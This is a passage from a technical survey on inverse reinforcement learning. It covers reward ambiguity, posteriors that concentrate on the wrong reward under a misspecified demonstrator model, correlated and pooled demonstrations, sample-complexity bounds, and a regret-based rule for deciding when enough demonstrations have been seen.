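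The ambiguity is larger still if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Suppose that handing over a cup succeeds 90% of the time and ends in a spill 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and −1 for a spill averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 8 for a spill. The two rewards therefore lead to the same decisions in this environment. If the cup is fuller and half the attempts end in a spill, the averages become 0 and 4, so the second reward makes spilling attractive. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose transition probabilities have changed and any average we choose, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment.

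This strong result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, the freedom shrinks to one number per state, as on the track. That restriction is an assumption about the person, and it would be a poor one in the spill example, because people usually care whether the coffee ends up on the floor. A new environment may also contain states that the demonstrator could never have reached, and the inferred rewards there depend on the prior, as in the lava example.

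Most applications, though, do not need full identification. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether demonstrations from two environments are enough for a third. If demonstrations from the third environment would remove no further ambiguity, every reward that fits the first two already leads to the best policy in the third. The investment model passed this test without any assumption about features. The two observed firms faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the rewards that fitted both firms also gave the right policy for a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6.

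They found the same in a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. The agent cannot influence the wind, so a bonus for every moment of north wind would not change its behaviour, and no number of demonstrators can reveal whether the reward includes one. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, adding more removed no further ambiguity, and the learned reward produced the best policy for an unseen pattern. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the wind. If a later version could switch on a fan, it would have to decide how much wind to make, and demonstrations from people who had no control over the wind would not show how much they wanted.

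## The view that a concentrated posterior can settle on the wrong objective

Varying the conditions helps only if the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. If the learner is wrong about that, more demonstrations still narrow the posterior, but they can narrow it around a reward the demonstrator doesn't have. A missing feature caused a similar error in the coffee experiment, where the learner mistook a path around the person for an attempt to avoid the laptop.

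A mistake by the demonstrator can have the same effect. In the cup example, suppose the demonstrator wants to spare the laptop, with weights of −1 per step and −2 per step near the laptop, but misjudges distances. The direct route brings the cup near the laptop for two steps, but the demonstrator thinks it is only half a step. They therefore value the direct route at −7 and the detour at −8, and take the detour only 27% of the time. The learner uses the correct distances and models the demonstrator as using them too. Under that model, someone who wants to spare the laptop takes the detour 88% of the time, and someone in a hurry takes it 12% of the time. Each detour adds 2 to the log-odds in favour of sparing the laptop and each direct run subtracts 2, so the log-odds fall by an average of 0.92 per demonstration. After ten demonstrations they average −9.2, or odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour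 of hurrying.

### Convergence on the closest candidate

Write P₀ for the real distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour, which need not match the predictions of any candidate reward. The average term in the log-odds between R₁ and R₂ is then

KL(P₀‖R₂) − KL(P₀‖R₁).

The log-odds between two rewards drift towards the one whose predictions diverge less from the real behaviour, even if both predict it badly. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior ends up confined to a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct and no two parameter values predict the same data. If the model is wrong, the set may contain several values, and the posterior need not settle on any fixed distribution over them.

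In the cup example, suppose the demonstrator thinks the direct route brings the cup near the laptop for one step. Both routes then seem equally good, so the demonstrator takes each half the time, and "spare the laptop" and "hurry" fit this behaviour equally badly. The log-odds between them follow a random walk in steps of 2. After 100 demonstrations, there is a 92% chance that the odds favour one reward by at least 55 to 1, and it is equally likely to be either. The learner is nearly always confident in one reward, but which one can change as more demonstrations arrive.

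This instability requires a tie. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges on a single point, and finds that it does so for exponential models under mild assumptions. The trajectory form of the Boltzmann model is an exponential model if the features and the available paths are fixed. The closest weights are then those whose predicted average features equal the demonstrator's real averages.

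Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out how the posterior narrows around that point. With many observations,

P(w|D) ≈ N(ŵ, [nV]⁻¹),

where V is the curvature of the divergence at the closest weights. The only change from the correctly specified case is that V replaces the Fisher information, so the width is still proportional to 1/√n. If the misjudging demonstrator's laptop weight is the only unknown, the posterior converges on −0.5 instead of −2. Its standard deviation is 0.11 after 100 demonstrations and 0.011 after 10,000. The true weight is therefore 13 standard deviations away at first and 133 later, and a rule that stops collecting data once the posterior is narrow would stop at the wrong answer.

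A posterior can have the wrong width even when it is centred on the right value. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes that their standard deviation is 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95% credible interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the mean but is wider than necessary. In the trajectory form, a learner is overconfident about the closest weights when the features vary more in reality than in the model's predictions.

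### Mistakes that look like preferences

One response is to infer the demonstrator's mistakes along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward R into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. One can always define a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward, so behaviour cannot rule out any reward. Observing the person in more environments, which is the remedy for potential shaping, doesn't change this.

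Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
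- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The second pair is a form of plain copying, much like "push right" on the track. They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length. Under that reversal, a person who protects a laptop with moderate skill is described as someone who wants to ruin it and is very bad at doing so.

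Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture. The sign reversal doesn't depend on it, but that result is weaker than it first appears. If the reversed pair needs ten more bits than the original, a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit favours the original by about 1,000 to 1, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reversed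 pair is the one that needs more bits.

They also apply an earlier result that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. If the planner is unknown, behaviour cannot rule out that reward. This is a worst-case result and does not show that such a reward is likely. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rationality that do not come from observation. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and it removes the ambiguity by fixing the planner, though it may fix the wrong one.

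### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward which, under its model, exactly reproduces the demonstrator's policy. They judge the learned reward by whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a second standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

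| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, action form | Any, as long as the most likely actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |
| Perfectly optimal demonstrator | None | None |

For the first column of errors, the Boltzmann result also requires the demonstrator to take every action with some probability. The misjudging demonstrator fails the test because they take the detour, which is the better route, only 27% of the time. If they thought the direct route brought the cup near the laptop for one and a half steps, they would take the detour 73% of the time. The learner would then infer a laptop weight of −1.5, which is still wrong, but the detour would still be the best route in that scene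 under that weight.

None of the three models is robust to an arbitrary error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Suppose someone can have a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 3 after four more steps, and discounts the future by 0.7 per step. The later reward is worth 0.72 to them now, so they slightly prefer the immediate one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 explains the same choices by inferring that the later reward is 0.88. It then wrongly ranks the first reward above the second when both are equally close. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They add that their standards are all or nothing, and that a nearly correct discount factor presumably leads to nearly correct policies.

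### How large the error in the reward can become

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the inferred reward when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. They study learners that return the most likely reward parameters θ, which is where a posterior centres when data are plentiful. They first show that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state, yet for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

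The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, someone with an extreme value of θ is a billion times more attracted to a tiny interval around one action than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly affects the divergence between the two policies. But an action inside it is strong evidence for the extreme value, and a learner that doesn't know about the attraction misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, since people who like one action usually like nearby actions too.

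Their second result rules out these sharp spikes by requiring the log-likelihood to curve downwards everywhere, as a function of θ, by at least some amount c. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(demonstrator‖model),

where the divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, under the true reward. The bound is on the squared error, so a fourfold improvement in the model halves the bound on the error itself.

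Correlated features weaken this guarantee. In the trajectory form, c is at most the information that a demonstration contains about the least informative direction. In the two-feature calculation, that information is 0.05 when r = 0.95, so the bound is at least 40 times the divergence. When r = 1, there is no bound. Hong and colleagues exclude ambiguity by assuming a unique best answer, but a small mistake in the human model does the most damage in directions about which the demonstrations contain little information.

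For particular biases, the bounds are also loose. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this allows a divergence of about 9 nats. A divergence of 1.76 was enough to separate two rewards after a couple of demonstrations. The formula shows that the error shrinks with the bias, but it doesn't promise that the error is small.

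Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators chose between a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. Some underestimated how often a move went astray, and others were too impatient. In a spacecraft-landing game, some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others were still learning to fly. In every case, small divergences from the learner's model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward estimate improved as the learner's model shifted gradually from near-optimal play towards this policy.

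Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With only one unknown, the learner could not mistake one motive for another, so the experiments provide little evidence about cases such as the laptop and the bystander.

### Fifty demonstrations that count as two

Repeated demonstrations by one person are not independent, because they all reflect that person's height, grip and habits. Surveys of pupils in classes or patients in clinics have the same problem. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. Here each group is one person's demonstrations, and the measurement is a feature such as the average distance from the laptop.

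*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which a sample must grow if each group supplies m observations:

DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

For 50 demonstrations from one person and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5. Dividing 50 by 25.5 gives 1.96, so these demonstrations provide about as much information on feature averages as two independent ones. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of collecting 50 demonstrations.

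| Demonstrators and demonstrations each | Effective number, ρ = 0.02 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 50 each | 25 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 people, 10 each | 42 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 10 people, 5 each | 46 | 28 | 17 |
| 50 people, 1 each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

As one person gives more demonstrations, the effective number of demonstrations approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ = 0.5 and one person gave all 390 demonstrations needed to separate two features with a correlation of 0.95, those demonstrations would count as about two.

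Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, warn that ignoring such groups makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the example with 50 demonstrations, a learner that ignored them would compute a standard deviation about a fifth of what it should be, and its 95% interval would contain the true average only about 30% of the time. The correlation of 0.5 in that example is only an illustration, and it is much higher than the correlations they measured for 112 characteristics of patients in 73 practices, which had a median of 0.0185. But one person's runs past the same laptop are probably more alike than different patients of the same doctor.

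Whether a demonstrator's stable tastes mislead the learner depends on whose preferences it is meant to infer. They are a sample of one if the goal is to learn what people in general want, but they are what the learner needs if the goal is to learn what that person wants. In the second case, only stable habits unrelated to the reward are misleading, and the demonstrations alone don't distinguish those habits from tastes.

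A posterior can still converge when the data are dependent, as Mildner's rates show, although the same paper gives a counterexample to a rate theorem published by Shalizi in 2009. The usual repair for a posterior that is too narrow is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called a learning rate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares ways of choosing this power, because under a wrong model the coverage of credible regions can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. In the example, a power of 1/25.5 would correct the width, but with plenty of data it would barely move the centre, so it cannot correct a systematic mistake.

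### Near-duplicates among the alternatives

Similar paths can also distort the inference when the demonstrator doesn't take them. The Boltzmann model counts each path separately, and a robot arm can make the same movement in countless nearly identical ways. In the cup example, one detour multiplies the odds of sparing the laptop over hurrying by 7.4. If the learner's list contains ten nearly identical detours and one direct route, taking any one of those detours multiplies the odds by only 1.7. If it contains ten direct routes and one detour, the factor is 32. These differences come only from how finely the learner divides up the alternatives, since the demonstrator does the same thing each time.

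Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction in *LESS is More*. They divide each path's weight by its total similarity to all the available paths:

P(τ|w) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′),

where s is largest when two paths have the same features and falls as their features move apart. Ten identical detours then share the weight of one, and the factor returns to 7.4.

In simulations with eight objectives and 150 random seeds, each model inferred the objective better when the demonstrations came from that model. The Boltzmann model can become too sure of its answer. In one example, two demonstrations passed close to an obstacle and had many similar alternatives, while the rest kept away from both obstacles and had few. The Boltzmann learner almost ignored the first two and confidently concluded that the demonstrator wanted to avoid both obstacles. This was correct, but Bobu and colleagues point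 out that the learner would have been confidently wrong if the two paths near the obstacle had been the unusual ones.

Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm and repeated the inference with ten random samples of alternative paths. For single demonstrations in a task about avoiding a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model when each sample contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or more, the difference disappeared. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann posteriors were more consistent, at least with small samples. They think a few demonstrations with unusual features dominated the result. The true objectives were unknown, so this consistency is not evidence that the Boltzmann model inferred the right ones.

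### Pooling people who want different things

Combining demonstrators reduces the problem of repeated habits, but it creates another problem if the demonstrators have different objectives. Suppose half of them want to spare the laptop and take the detour 88% of the time, while the other half are in a hurry and take it 12% of the time. Overall, they take each route equally often. A learner that assumes a single reward estimates the laptop weight at −1, which makes the two routes equally good. The real weights are −2 for the first group and 0 for the second. After 100 demonstrations, one from each person, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, so both real weights are ten standard deviations from its centre. After 10,000 demonstrations, they are 100 standard deviations away.

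This kind of disagreement also produces the dependence described above. If each person gives several demonstrations, the intraclass correlation in this example is 0.58, because most of the variation in routes is between people.

Mixture models give each group of trajectories its own reward. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) builds on earlier work by Choi and Kim that also infers the number of groups. The algorithm reconsiders each trajectory's group in turn. It assigns the trajectory to an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the trajectory's likelihood under that group's weights. It starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant times the likelihood under newly drawn weights. The algorithm then adjusts each group's weights and repeats.

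The algorithm was tested on a grid of 100 cells containing coloured objects. Ten trajectories came from an agent that liked red and disliked blue, and ten from one with the opposite preferences. After 500 rounds, the algorithm had sorted all 20 trajectories correctly, scoring 1 on an index where 0 means no better than chance. A single-reward learner always scores 0 on this index because it puts all the trajectories in one group.

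The algorithm did worse at recovering the reward weights. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, its average error was 1.355, against 1.194 for the single-reward learner. Vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so by this measure the recovered weights were hardly closer to the true ones than an unrelated direction would be. Katupilla and Lakshminath say that the two errors measure different things and that their algorithm recovered the weights on red and blue. But the grid contained no blue objects, so the second agent could only show that it avoided red.

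Sorting became harder with a third agent that liked black objects. The index fell to 0.58, and to 0.48 on another grid with all three colours, because the agents' trajectories overlapped too much. A mixture model can separate people only if their behaviour differs, so it would put those who protect the laptop and those who protect the bystander in the same group. It also needs enough behaviour from each person. If everyone in the pooled cup example gave only one demonstration, two opposed groups would look exactly like one group with no preference between the routes.

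### Better models and checks

The most direct remedy is a more realistic model of the demonstrator. In simulations that included a driving task, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference was much worse when the learner assumed the Boltzmann model for a demonstrator with a systematic bias. But the learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. For example, allowing for short-sightedness helped even when the learner assumed the wrong form of it. Together with Hong and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that even an imperfect model of the real bias helps. The learner still has to get the type of bias from somewhere other than the demonstrations.

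Knowing how much demonstrators differ in skill can also help narrow down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds demonstrators who perform worse than the best one, with a known limit on how much worse. In a problem with a single decision, if the best demonstrator chooses one action and a weaker one chooses another, the rewards for the two actions can differ by at most that limit. This rules out many rewards when the weaker demonstrator is nearly optimal but behaves differently from the best one. However, a limit set too low can exclude the true reward.

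Another option is to infer β instead of fixing it. If the scale of the weights is fixed, a low β can indicate that no candidate explains the demonstrations well. Bobu and colleagues used this to recognise some of the coffee demonstrations that their features couldn't explain. But a low β doesn't identify the reason. In the pooled cup example, people with firm but opposite preferences would look like people who choose at random. Inferring β also doesn't reveal a mistake that happens to match another reward. And in Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β is the only error that leaves the Boltzmann learner's ranking of policies unchanged, so correcting it doesn't fix the errors that change the ranking.

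The learner can also check its predictions on behaviour it didn't use for the inference. This works when no candidate reward can reproduce what people do. Suppose people can carry the cup low, at middle height or high, which a single feature records as −1, 0 and 1. Half of them have a weight of −3 on this feature and half have a weight of 3. A learner that assumes everyone has the same reward settles on a weight of 0 and predicts that a third of the cups will be carried at middle height, but the real share is about 5%. In 20 new demonstrations, it would predict about seven such cups, when there would be about one. With only two routes, as in the pooled cup example, a weight of −1 predicts the overall proportions perfectly, so the check would have to compare several demonstrations from the same person.

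Good predictions can't show that a reward is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs predict behaviour perfectly. The demonstrator who misjudges the distance to the laptop is a small example. In the original scene, a laptop weight of −0.5 exactly predicts the observed detour rate of 27%. If the demonstrator judged the distance correctly in another scene, they would take the detour 88% of the time, and a few demonstrations would expose the error. But someone who always perceives a quarter of the real exposure and has a weight of −2 makes the same choices in every scene as someone who perceives it correctly and has a weight of −0.5. The learner can tell them apart only with information about how close each person thought the cup was.

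## How many demonstrations are enough

How many demonstrations are enough depends on what the learner has to get right. In the cup example, two detours are enough for the arm to carry cups well past the original laptop and bystander, but no number of such detours would show whether the demonstrator was protecting the laptop or the bystander. Researchers have therefore studied two goals, recovering the reward (or at least the set of rewards that explain the behaviour) and finding a policy with low regret. The published numbers range from five demonstrations to more than three million, partly because one "sample" can be a whole trajectory, a single action in a single state, or one observed transition between states.

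### A minimum for recovering the reward

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the least data that could be enough. In their setting, there are n states and the reward depends only on the state. The learner is given the demonstrator's action in every state and can assume that this policy is optimal. It uses a record of m successive states to estimate where the actions lead, and each state in the record counts as one sample. It succeeds if it finds any reward under which the demonstrator's policy is the best one.

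To exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, they require a margin. The absolute values of the reward must add up to 1, and in every state the demonstrated action must beat each alternative by at least b:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ b.

This is Ng and Russell's condition with b in place of zero. (Komanduru and Honorio write β for the margin, which has nothing to do with the β of the Boltzmann model.)

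Their proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard tool for showing that a task needs a certain amount of information. Imagine a list of M problems that look almost alike, each with a reward that works in that problem and fails in all the others. Someone picks a problem at random, and the learner sees a record from it. A learner that finds a working reward has thereby identified the problem. Fano's inequality limits how often it can do so:

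P(failure) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log M,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount that the record reveals about which problem it came from. If each observed move reveals little, the record has to be long.

Komanduru and Honorio build the list by spacing points evenly on a sphere and deriving one problem from each group of neighbouring points. In every problem, each action leads to each of the n states with a probability close to 1/n, so the problems are hard to tell apart. In their main case there are n problems, and for large n each observed move provides at most about 3.4/(n − 1) nats of information. The learner needs roughly half of log n nats to succeed more than half the time, so the record must grow in proportion to n log n. With 100 states, every method fails at least half the time if the record has 47 states or fewer. With 1,000 states, the same is true of records with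 807 states or fewer.

A small margin makes the problem harder, because this minimum grows with 1/b². In a test with seven states, seven actions and a margin of about 0.0032, the formula gives a minimum of about 370 observed states. Komanduru and Honorio tried five methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's with a sparse prior. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of observed states was near or below the minimum, and they improved only when it was well above.

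This is the amount of data the learner needs to find out what the other actions would have led to. It is not a minimum number of demonstrations, since the learner knew the demonstrator's whole policy from the start. A robot arm with an accurate simulator of its own movements wouldn't need to collect this data.

### Estimating every reward that fits

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more demanding target. Their learner has to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. This postpones the choice between those rewards. The task has S states and A actions and lasts H steps, without discounting. The reward lies between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. A reward r belongs to the set exactly when, for every step h, we can write it as

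r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − c_h(s, a).

Here p_h gives the transition probabilities at step h, and V_h is any function of the state, set to zero after the last step. The penalty c_h(s, a) is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The V terms represent the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for demonstrators who choose with some randomness. The penalties add more ambiguity, because a demonstrator who never errs doesn't show how much worse the rejected actions are.

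To get one sample, the learner chooses a state, an action and a step. It receives one next state, drawn from the transition probabilities, and one action, drawn from the demonstrator's policy in the chosen state. This is more access than a learner would usually have, since few people would answer questions about every state a robot might be in.

Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance. Two sets of rewards are within ε of each other if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε in every state, action and step. The learner has to get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. If the transition probabilities stay the same over time, then in the hardest problems it needs on average at least

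(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. If they change from step to step, H³ replaces H² and 1/1024 replaces 1/512. The two terms in the last bracket come from two kinds of hard problem. In one, a single action is slightly more likely than the rest to lead somewhere good, and the learner has to find out which. In the other, every action spreads its outcomes over many states in a slightly different pattern, and the learner has to estimate all those patterns.

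A simple method takes one sample for every state, action and step, and repeats until its error bounds fall below ε. Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as the minimum, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants differ so much that with 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the minimum is about 4,800 samples, while the simple method's guarantee requires about 590 million. The theory therefore describes how the difficulty grows but is of little use for planning how much data to collect.

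Both figures again take the demonstrator's policy as known. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and step, the learner can find the policy by asking one question for each state and step, which takes 120 questions in this example. It takes longer if the demonstrator alternates between equally good actions, because the learner has to see each of them at least once. The number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest action becomes rarer. Action frequencies don't otherwise affect this learner, whereas a Boltzmann learner gets much of its information from them.

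Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make the estimate sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose the true reward is 1 in a good state and −1 in a bad one. The demonstrator chooses an action with a slightly better than even chance of ending in the good state over an alternative with exactly even chances. If the learner estimates the first chance as just below even, it concludes that the bad state must be worth at least as much as the good one. The closest reward to the true one that it still allows is 0 in both states, which is wrong by 1 in each, however small the error in the estimated chance. The same restriction removed the ambiguity on the track with three positions, but there the learner knew the transition probabilities exactly.

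### Large state spaces and fixed recordings

Real tasks can have millions of states, so a bound that grows with the number of states, S, is discouraging. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) assumed that both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. They showed that learning the feasible set still takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to S, even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. The features describe the environment, but the learner can't infer from them what the demonstrator would do in a state it hasn't asked about. If the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, the dependence on S disappears.

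They therefore switched to estimating how much value the demonstrator's policy loses under each candidate reward r, compared with the best policy for r. The feasible rewards are those with a loss of zero. Estimating this loss to within ε for every linear reward takes a number of demonstrated trajectories that grows in proportion to H³d log(1/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on S.

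Their example is a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a vegetable soup at −1, and who always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has a loss of only 0.01, so the learner rightly treats it as nearly correct. But a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup has the same loss, although it is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that no score based on these demonstrations can avoid this problem, because the person never shows what they think of the cake or the soup.

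A less reliable demonstrator would reveal more. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this person would choose the muffin and the cake 47% of the time each, and the soup 6% of the time. After about four choices, the average log-odds against the third reward would be equivalent to 20 to 1. A learner that assumes perfect choices cannot use this information about rejected options.

Most learners can't question the demonstrator and have only a fixed set of recordings. For that case, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that the number of demonstrated trajectories does not depend on the accuracy ε at all. If the demonstrator is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what they do there, so the recordings only have to cover every state that the demonstrator visits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a 2025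 paper on reward centroids, contains a simple calculation of how long this takes. If the demonstrator visits K states and each trajectory has at least a probability p of passing through any given one of them, the chance that N trajectories miss at least one state is at most

K(1 − p)^N.

If each trajectory has probability p of including the rarest of K states, N = log(K/δ)/p trajectories are enough to keep the probability of missing at least one state below δ. For 20 states and δ = 0.05, that is about 120 trajectories if the rarest state appears in 5% of them, and about 600 if it appears in 1%.

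The accuracy has to come from a second set of recordings, made by someone who also tries other actions. Without these, the learner has no data on where the rejected actions lead. The only reward functions certain to fit are then those that give the demonstrated action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. "Push right" on the track is one example. Lazzati and colleagues observe that restricting IRL to such reward functions brings it closer to plain copying.

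All these results assume an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines a feasible set for several suboptimal demonstrators and proves that it shrinks monotonically.

### Why these bounds are not rates of concentration

For the feasible set, as in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, halving the error takes about four times as much data. In the theorem, the error is the width of the posterior over identifiable weights, while for the feasible set it is the distance between the estimated set and the true one. More data bring the estimate closer to the true set but don't make the true set smaller. In the track example, three free numbers would remain undetermined even if the feasible set were known exactly.

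The bounds also involve no prior or posterior over rewards, so they don't show how much probability a Bayesian learner would place near the true reward. They apply to the hardest problem in a large class, whereas a contraction rate usually applies to a particular true reward and may be much faster. And many of the samples they count are observations of the environment rather than the person. Putting the number of states in a kitchen into Komanduru and Honorio's n log n bound therefore doesn't give the number of demonstrations a robot would need there.

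### A stopping rule based on regret

A robot that only has to perform well can stop much earlier. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide when it has seen enough. They measure regret by the normalised expected value difference (nEVD):

nEVD(π, R) = (V\*_R − V^π_R) / (V\*_R − V^rand_R),

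where V\*_R is the value of the best policy under reward R, V^π_R is the value of the robot's policy, and V^rand_R is the value of choosing actions at random. All three are averages over the possible starting states. A result of 0 means that the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means that it is no better than random. Without the denominator, a threshold would be meaningless, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing what anyone wants.

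The robot doesn't know the true reward, so, like the method of Brown, Cui and Niekum, it uses a high percentile of the regret under rewards sampled from the posterior. In finance, this percentile is called the value-at-risk. At level α, it is the smallest number that the nEVD stays at or below with probability at least α. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced this kind of bound for regret. Trinh and colleagues turned it into a stopping rule, with a threshold ε that the user chooses:

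1. The robot receives one demonstration, which in their grid and driving tasks is one state and the action taken there, and updates the posterior.
2. It draws N rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and finds the best policy for the most probable reward. This is the policy it would use.
3. For each sampled reward, it computes the value of that policy, of the best policy and of the random policy, and from these the nEVD.
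4. It sorts the N results from lowest to highest and picks one slightly above the α-quantile, to allow for the limited number of samples. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, it takes the 961st result rather than the 950th.
5. If this number is at or below ε, the robot announces that it has seen enough. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

The allowance in the fourth step gives 95% confidence that the chosen number is at least as high as the posterior's true value-at-risk. It covers only sampling error, not errors in the posterior itself.

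In the cup example, suppose the arm chooses at random between the two routes when it has no policy. The detour has an nEVD of 0 if the demonstrator wants to spare the laptop or the bystander, and 2 if the demonstrator is in a hurry. An nEVD above 1 means the policy is worse than random. After one detour, the probability of haste is still 6.3%, so the value-at-risk at the 95% level is 2. After two detours, the probability of haste is 0.9%, the value-at-risk is 0, and the robot stops.

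### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Trinh and colleagues first tested the bound on five-by-five grids with four features. The bound was appropriately high after one or two demonstrations. After five or six, it was close to zero at all three levels (0.90, 0.95 and 0.99), and the true regret was below the bound in almost all the grids.

They then compared the regret rule with two simpler ones in larger tests: a grid world, a driving task, a spacecraft landing and a continuous world with a pit of lava. The first simpler rule stops when the policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. The second holds out one in every few demonstrations and stops when the policy predicts all the held-out ones. In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule almost always correctly identified when there were enough demonstrations, and it needed at least 25% fewer than the held-out check.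 The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer still but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations repeated one another, as happens when the conditions don't vary. In the spacecraft and lava tasks, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

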